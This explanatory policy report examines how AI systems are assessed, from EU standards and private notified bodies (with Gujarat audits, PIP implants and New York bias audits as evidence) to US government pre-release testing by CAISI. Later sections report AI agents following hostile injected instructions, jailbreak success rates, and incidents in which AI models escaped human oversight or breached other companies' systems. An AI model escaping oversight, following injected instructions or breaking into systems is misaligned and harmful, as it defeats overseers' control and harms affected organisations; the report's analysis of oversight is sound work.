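A supplier may advertise a false match rate of one in a million. That is usually the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, but identification compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. If the watchlist has 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match per search is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If 50,000 people walk past in a day, the system produces about 500 false alerts.

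If five of those passers-by are on the list and the system recognises four, staff get just over 500 alerts, of which only about one in 125 is correct.

The supplier would need a false match rate of one in 100 million to reduce the false alerts to five a day. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would require a test of 300 million independent comparisons with no false matches. Raising the threshold might achieve the rate, but the system would then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

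The calculation is approximate because some faces resemble many others, so the comparisons are not fully independent. But it shows why an accuracy standard has to specify the unit as well as the number. One in a million per comparison, one in 100 per search and 500 a day all describe the same system, and sellers will probably advertise the first figure.

### The duty to encourage benchmarks

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with organisations such as metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the metro software, it could be photographs from station entrances and a rule for counting errors.

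Benchmarks could give "appropriate" a firmer meaning without a legal threshold, by giving the assessor a reference point that did not come from the provider. If rival products raised one false alert per 100,000 passengers without missing more banned people than the provider's product did, the provider would struggle to defend one false alert per 1,000 as appropriate.

A face recognition benchmark can also mislead. If its photographs are public, developers can train their software on them, so someone has to keep part of the collection secret and replace it from time to time. Software that does well on passport photographs may still do poorly at a metro entrance. Building a benchmark requires pictures of many thousands of people from different groups, which raises data protection problems.

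The Commission only has to "encourage" the work. It has no deadline and does not have to run a benchmark or set a passing score. The Act does not require providers to use a benchmark either, unless a harmonised standard or common specification they follow requires it.

### Whether standards can settle acceptable risk to fundamental rights

If 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for jobs, and 600 of the younger and 400 of the older applicants meet the requirements, a tool that made no mistakes would select 60% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones. To select 500 from each group, it would have to reject 100 suitable younger applicants and accept 100 unsuitable older ones. Equal selection rates would therefore give the two groups different rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance.

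A standard on bias can define both measures and require providers to report them. Which one should prevail depends on matters that engineers cannot measure, such as whether the job really needs the requirements that exclude older people. EU discrimination law sets no general percentage below which a difference between groups is lawful. Courts usually decide case by case, looking at the reasons for a practice and whether it is proportionate. A committee that wrote a permitted difference into a standard would replace that judgement with a single figure for the whole Union.

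Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting at JTC 21 and that the public could not see which interests the experts represented. It relied on the EU Court of Justice's judgments in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group therefore wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public, and a better balance of interests on the committee.

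The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so these judgments do not give the public a right to working documents. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it does not help groups that want to influence the text, because the main decisions have already been made by the time it is cited. These groups can comment during the public enquiry, but they would still not know whose interests had shaped the draft.

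The Commission argued, regarding the committee's composition, that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who build AI systems. The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude them. The Commission also cited a survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and EU grants support it and similar organisations. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

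The survey does not settle the dispute. It counts experts but doesn't measure how many hours they work or how much text they write, and its "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. The Commission also acknowledged that it had no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, and that consumer, union and environmental groups find the long procedures costly. Without a public list of members, outsiders cannot confirm whether industry dominates the committee or its membership is balanced.

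The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards. But the Ombudsman suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

The standard-setters have a better answer on substance, which is that a private committee is not deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. The draft on risk management sets no acceptable level, so the provider has to choose one, and no notified body reviews that choice for a hiring tool.

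For uses where this is unacceptable, a public institution would have to set the limit. The legislature could set it in the Act, or the Commission could set it through common specifications, which Article 41 expressly allows when standards neglect fundamental rights. Either would be slow and controversial, but the people who decided would be publicly accountable. A rejected applicant can still go to court, because the presumption of conformity concerns only the AI Act and does not make a discriminatory rejection lawful.

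## What is known about the reliability of private assessors

The provider of a high-risk AI system normally chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. A body that refuses a certificate risks losing the client, and a reputation for strictness can drive away others. Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from building or selling high-risk systems, but it does not remove this incentive to be lenient. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

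Providers do not need certificates until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare an assessor's decisions with the performance of the AI systems it certified. Most of the evidence comes from other fields where companies hire their own inspectors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory.

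In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reformed audit system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years and left the rest under the existing system.

| | Existing system (240 factories) | Reformed system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
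| Payment | The factory paid a price it negotiated | A common fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | No routine re-checks | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of factories under the existing system, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the colleges' readings were within it. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Emissions vary from day to day, but this variation would raise a second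 reading as often as lower it, so it cannot explain such a large gap in one direction.

Under the reformed system, the gap between auditors' reports and re-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at factories under the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

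About six months after the last audits, factories under the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts and many stayed above it. The estimate depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

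The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, re-checks do little to reduce the value of a reputation for leniency if a factory can still choose its auditor.

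Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's national audit rules of 2025 are looser. They let either the company hire its auditor or the government assign one, Mongabay India (2025) reported.

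The incentives in the Gujarat trial resemble those under the AI Act. An AI provider has more at stake in one respect, because a notified body decides whether its product can go on sale, while a Gujarat auditor only reported to the regulator. But Gujarat had between 34 and 42 competing audit firms in each year of the trial. If only two or three bodies can certify emotion recognition, a strict one has less reason to fear losing clients.

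Some AI tests should be easier to re-check than smoke measurements. A second laboratory can run the same version of the metro's face-recognition software on the same photographs and should get almost the same error rates. But Gujarat had numerical limits for smoke. Where an AI test has no such limit, a re-check can confirm the error rate but can't show whether the assessor was right to accept it.

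### The PIP breast implants

In March 2010, French inspectors found that the breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities advised women to have them removed. PIP had sold an estimated 300,000 implants worldwide, according to the Parliament of Australia, though not all contained the unapproved gel.

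PIP's notified body was part of TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. It approved PIP's quality management system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design of the implants in 2004. It visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that period it never consulted business records or ordered a check of the implants, according to the facts set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017), known as *Schmitt*.

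French investigators reached a different view about the records. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relied on findings that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel, so the auditors could have seen the mismatch. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they learned an audit was coming. The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud and that asking the approved supplier would have confirmed it.

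### What *Schmitt* decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP was insolvent by then. Two German courts rejected the claim, and a third asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. The court gave three answers about the medical device directive in force at the time:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, check devices or examine business records.
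- If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.
- The notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but national law determined whether they could claim compensation from it.

The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, because the law sets strict requirements for their independence and competence. But it reasoned that a body must decide whether a certificate can remain valid, and could not do so properly if it were free to ignore warning signs. The requirement to carry liability insurance did not in itself entitle patients to compensation.

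The reasoning in *Schmitt* probably applies to the AI Act, although the case did not interpret it. Article 44 also requires a notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer complies. A court could therefore expect the body to follow up on warning signs, such as a provider having paid only 3,000 of the 30,000 volunteers it claims to have tested. The Act requires notified bodies to have insurance but does not set out when an injured person can claim against them, so compensation would again depend on national law.

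Leaving liability to national courts produced uneven results in the PIP cases, even within one country. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each in damages to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but set aside the damages, because the appeal court had held the company responsible for implants sold since April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The appeal court in Lyon had to reconsider the matter. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two further French rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by evidence. But the appeal court in Versailles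 had decided in the company's favour.

The PIP breast implant case shows how an assessor can follow the usual procedure for years and miss a fault that it could have found in its own audits. Because it is a single case of deliberate fraud, it cannot show how often notified bodies fail. An AI provider could deceive an assessor much as PIP did, by showing it one version of the software and selling another. Comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two versions would expose this, but only if the assessor obtained the version that customers use.

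### Stricter rules for medical devices

In 2017 the European Union replaced its medical device directives with two regulations and made every notified body apply for approval again. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it examines an applicant. A notified body must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. The AI Act requires neither joint examinations nor unannounced visits.

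The stricter approval process reduced the supply of assessors. Only about 20 bodies were approved when the main device regulation began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old directive. The number has since recovered, but waiting times grew, and certification now commonly takes more than a year. The shortage of assessors and the heavier demands for clinical evidence probably both contributed. Waiting times alone cannot show how much each contributed, or whether the stricter checks caught more faulty devices, which matters more for judging reliability.

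Bodies also differed widely in how they worked. Some re-examined only selected documents when a certificate came up for renewal, while others almost repeated the original assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), adopted in May, therefore sets maximum times for device assessments under agreements signed from 25 February 2027:

- 30 days to review the application and sign the contract
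- 120 days to audit the quality management system
- 90 days to examine the product, normally at the same time as the audit
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate

If the audit and the product examination run in parallel, these limits add up to 170 days. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, normally up to four times during the audit and four during the product examination. The rules leave the length of these pauses to agreement, so an assessment could still take much longer than 170 days. A notified body may not refuse a certificate only because the time limit has passed.

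Bodies must also itemise their price estimates, warn the manufacturer if the cost will rise by more than 10%, and avoid repeating the full assessment at renewal. MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) welcomed the regulation as a response to long-standing complaints about unpredictability.

From 2028 every notified body for devices must publish a yearly report on how long its assessments took and their median cost. Manufacturers can then compare bodies by speed and price, but the reports need not cover accuracy, such as how many certified devices later proved unsafe. Price competition was part of the problem in Gujarat, so these reports could increase the pressure on careful assessors.

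These deadlines do not apply to a biometric system assessed under Annex VII of the AI Act. But for diagnostic software, one notified body checks the device and AI requirements together, so it will presumably have to fit the AI checks into the same timetable.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

The most direct evidence about compulsory AI audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the result and tell applicants that they use it.

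The audit is much narrower than an assessment under the AI Act. As AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the common warning threshold of 0.80. The law does not prohibit using a tool with a low ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, and an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool or has decided that the law does not cover the one it uses.

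New York City did little to check which employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA reports that the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

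Neither investigation tested whether the private auditors had calculated the ratios correctly, so they provide little evidence of whether the auditors were honest. They are relevant to the EU because of the system surrounding the audits. Providers of hiring tools have similar discretion under the AI Act's exemption, but they must register the tools they exempt, which gives authorities a list to check. The Comptroller's review was similar to the re-checks in Gujarat, except that it exposed errors by a public authority. Replacing private assessors with public ones would remove the commercial incentive, but the public assessors' work would also need to be checked.

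### How trial assessments could help

Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision, could provide better evidence. An authority could give two notified bodies the same system with several known faults, such as test photographs that also appear in the training data or an undocumented change of model. It could then compare how many faults each body found and whether they reached the same decision. If one body knew about the trial and the other believed it was working for an ordinary client, the comparison would also show whether assessors behave differently when they know they are being tested.

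Only a trial with real assessors would show how consistently they apply a published procedure for assessing AI, such as the one by Floridi and colleagues that Jacobs and colleagues mention.

### The case for private assessors

TÜV Rheinland's defence in the PIP case is that the manufacturer deceived it. In *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the company points out that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud in a decision that became final in 2018. It also cites the Versailles court's view that the company could not be blamed for leaving out additional measures such as unannounced visits. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it stresses that the appeal courts had reached very different conclusions.

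This defence has some merit, because a notified body isn't a police force and a manufacturer that hides materials before every visit can mislead a competent auditor. It is weaker for 2004, when PIP had not hidden the evidence in its purchasing records.

A broader argument for private assessors is that they can work across many countries and product types, can hire specialists faster than most public authorities, and could lose other clients if a scandal damaged their reputation. The results from Gujarat partly support keeping them, since the same private firms reported more accurately once the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their work. But those firms had already risked a ban for false reports, and the threat did not keep them honest when hardly anyone checked.

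### Remedies, and which of them the AI Act contains

| Remedy | Evidence | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | No. The provider normally chooses. The Commission chooses for some systems under the AI Office, and a public authority assesses biometric systems for the police |
| Payment from a common fund | Part of the same package | No. The provider pays the notified body directly, even when the Commission has chosen it |
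| Random re-checks | Part of the same package | Partly. Authorities can demand files and investigate, but need not re-check a fixed share of certificates |
| Liability to injured people | Slow and uneven results in the PIP cases | Partly. Insurance is compulsory, but national law decides who can claim |
| Public reports | Few reports appeared under Local Law 144, and device reports will cover time and cost | Partly. The EU database holds a copy of the certificate, but the Act does not require publication of the full assessment |

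Random assignment would be hard to introduce soon because it requires several bodies competent to assess the same kind of system, and some codes may have only one or two at first. A common fund is more practical. Providers could pay a fixed fee to a public authority, which would pass it on to the assessing body whatever the result. The Commission already chooses the notified body for systems under the AI Office, so a fund there would remove most of the remaining financial tie between provider and assessor.

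Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful, but it works slowly. More than 13 years after French inspectors discovered the PIP breast implant fraud, the courts were still deciding what TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system, owed. People harmed by AI would often find it harder to bring a claim than the PIP patients did, because they may not know that a system made an error about them, let alone that an assessor should have found the fault.

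Re-checks look like the best place to start. They do not require a large pool of notified bodies, and market surveillance authorities could probably begin with their existing powers. But Gujarat's rate of 20% might be too low for AI. If a body has issued ten unsound certificates, re-checking a random fifth of all certificates has about an 89% chance of including at least one unsound one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it has issued only three, the chance is about 49%. In the first years, when there will be few certificates, authorities would do better to re-check them all.

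## How the US government tests AI models before release

US government staff test some of the most capable AI models themselves, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. CAISI looks for dangers to national security, such as a model's ability to help with hacking or chemical weapons. It does not check whether a hiring tool is fair or a lift controller is safe.

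### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The programme began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order led to the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI, which would stay within NIST, as NIST (2025) reported. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its new tasks, which include assessing foreign AI systems and identifying AI capabilities in cyberattacks, biology or chemical weapons that could threaten national security. Observers expected the centre to shift its focus from safety to speeding up the industry, but it kept testing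 models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI policy plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

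### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a second voluntary procedure within 60 days:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
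3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which only had to consult NIST.

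Soon afterwards, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications.

The administration finished the voluntary testing procedure by 3 August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how agencies would report the results. More than a month later, the White House had still not published the procedure, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

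In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under national intelligence director Jay Clayton. It was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that it began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

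CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its official NIST page, which describes much the same role as industry's main contact for testing. The centre's best-known evaluations carry the name CAISI.

### How a test works

The developer first gives CAISI access to the model. According to NIST, developers often provide a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block some of its answers.

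Testers remove the safeguards because a refusal reveals little about a model's ability. A model that declines to attack a simulated computer network may be unable to do it, or it may be able but trained to refuse. Without the safeguards, testers can tell which. If the model still fails, the safeguards matter less for this risk. If it succeeds, the public depends on them, and the version that customers will use needs a separate test of how well they work.

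CAISI's staff run the tests, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. In 2026 the tests were to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from May.

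The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST has not described what happens there, but a realistic hacking test might use weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and a weapons test might require knowledge that the government keeps secret. Specialists with security clearance can compare the model's answers with that knowledge, which an ordinary commercial laboratory could not do. However, outsiders cannot check whether a classified test was well designed.

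After the test, CAISI shares information with the developer, which can then voluntarily improve the product. Under the June order, however, agencies share the NSA's classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model solved.

The public usually learns much less. The administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements, and neither the official announcement nor the order commits the government to publishing results for each model. CAISI does publish general guidance, such as a draft on measuring uplift (how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

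### What the agreements do not create

The agreements give the government access to models, but the official statements don't mention a legal duty to submit them. NIST calls the arrangements collaborations, and the executive order calls its procedure voluntary. In May 2026 the government had no legal authority to require reviews before release, according to *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (Tom's Hardware). A developer without an agreement can release a model without first giving CAISI access to it.

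The tests have no pass mark. The NSA's threshold only determines which models the government asks to examine for longer, not whether a model has failed or is safe. NIST's announcement describes evaluations and feedback, but no certificate. A company could still lose sales over a poor result, because CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations for federal purchasing.

The order rules out using its testing provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

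The government used such powers the same month, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Hiru News called the measure an export-control ban, and Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the administration was blocking foreign nationals from using the company's most advanced systems. Mythos returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

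The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed to a staged release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

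CAISI's agreements give it no veto, but a company that had just watched the government restrict a competitor's models had good reason to worry about refusing a request. The result was a kind of approval process without published criteria, a deadline or a clear procedure for appeal. Companies were also unsure who was in charge, since one intervention came from the White House and the other from the Commerce Department.

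### What the published evaluations found

CAISI's published evaluations are mostly of Chinese models that anyone can download. The administration's AI policy plan specifically directs CAISI to publish these evaluations. They show how CAISI designs a test, but not what it does with early access to an American model.

The first large evaluation appeared in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

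The differences in safeguards were much larger. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In CAISI's tests of AI agents, those based on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The agents were tested in a simulated environment, so the results measure susceptibility, not how often such attacks succeed in practice.

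Gaps this large are unlikely to come from small differences in the test setup. But Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. Though this political framing doesn't make the results wrong, it is a reason to have another laboratory check them.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed itself to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, which stopped it from picking the ones that produced the result it wanted. It also gave the models comparable tools and computing budgets. To check that it was running DeepSeek's model correctly, it reproduced one of the company's own published scores. These are some of the results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026):

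| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
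| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields.

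On the published scale, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance (odds of 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5 to 1).

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked roughly equal to American models only two months old. Answers to public tests may have leaked into the training data, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek V4 also did poorly on hacking challenges drawn from a public platform. The model may be weaker at long tasks with many steps. Either way, the eight-month estimate depends on which benchmarks CAISI included and how it weighted them.

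The 2026 evaluation also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks compared. In 2025, CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. CAISI published the 2026 result about seven months after Lutnick had called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is modest evidence that its staff can report findings unwelcome to the administration.

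This second evaluation measured DeepSeek V4's general ability on nine benchmarks. None of them tested the model's safeguards or whether it could help with biological weapons, so the evaluation was not a safety assessment.

### Whether testing should stay voluntary

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gives the government access to both models and the engineers who understand them. Five major developers agreed to let the government test models before release, including some models without safeguards, though no law required it. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to force engineers to explain how the model behaves or to help testers get the best results from it. A company that fears a penalty might also share as little as the law permits.

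The government can also change an agreement faster than Congress can change a statute. CAISI and the companies wrote the agreements to be flexible because AI changes quickly. The European Union's standards missed their deadlines twice, which supports the case for flexibility. CAISI can also bring together specialists from NIST, the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and energy, some of whom know things about weapons that private assessors are not legally allowed to know.

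Some in the industry go further and object to restrictions on release. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that limiting access to the best American models would weaken the US in its race with other countries. This argument is weaker against testing than against delays, since a company can prepare for launch while its model is being tested.

Critics answer that voluntary access can disappear when it matters most. A company under commercial pressure could submit a model late, submit a weaker version or stop taking part. A coalition of advocacy groups made this argument in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Citing incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, the coalition asked for safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

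In the days before the White House finished its testing procedure, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Both companies had been under testing agreements since 2024. A test before public release does not cover everything a developer does with a model beforehand, so the breaches don't show that CAISI's tests were poor. The coalition therefore wanted models to be examined before companies use them internally, too. The 30-day window in the June order comes too late for that because it is tied to the release to partners.

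Some test results have to stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. That doesn't justify hiding the whole procedure, because the government could publish which risks it tests, who decides and how long a review takes without revealing any test questions.

The centre is also exposed to political pressure. Its director in May 2026, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out within four days. Officials could decide whether the centre published its reviews. Under government testing, companies don't pay their own assessor, but the assessor answers to politicians who want American companies to win.

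The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using these centres would probably improve the technical work, but they would be only partly independent, because they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

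### The bills before Congress

Congress has considered several ways to give the testing a legal basis. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would establish CAISI by statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre now exists only because a Commerce Secretary created it. The draft would also require developers to undergo audits by private bodies that CAISI licenses, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

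The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, grew out of the same plan. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

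*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests | Main change from voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
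| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation regime, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and tests also come before internal use |

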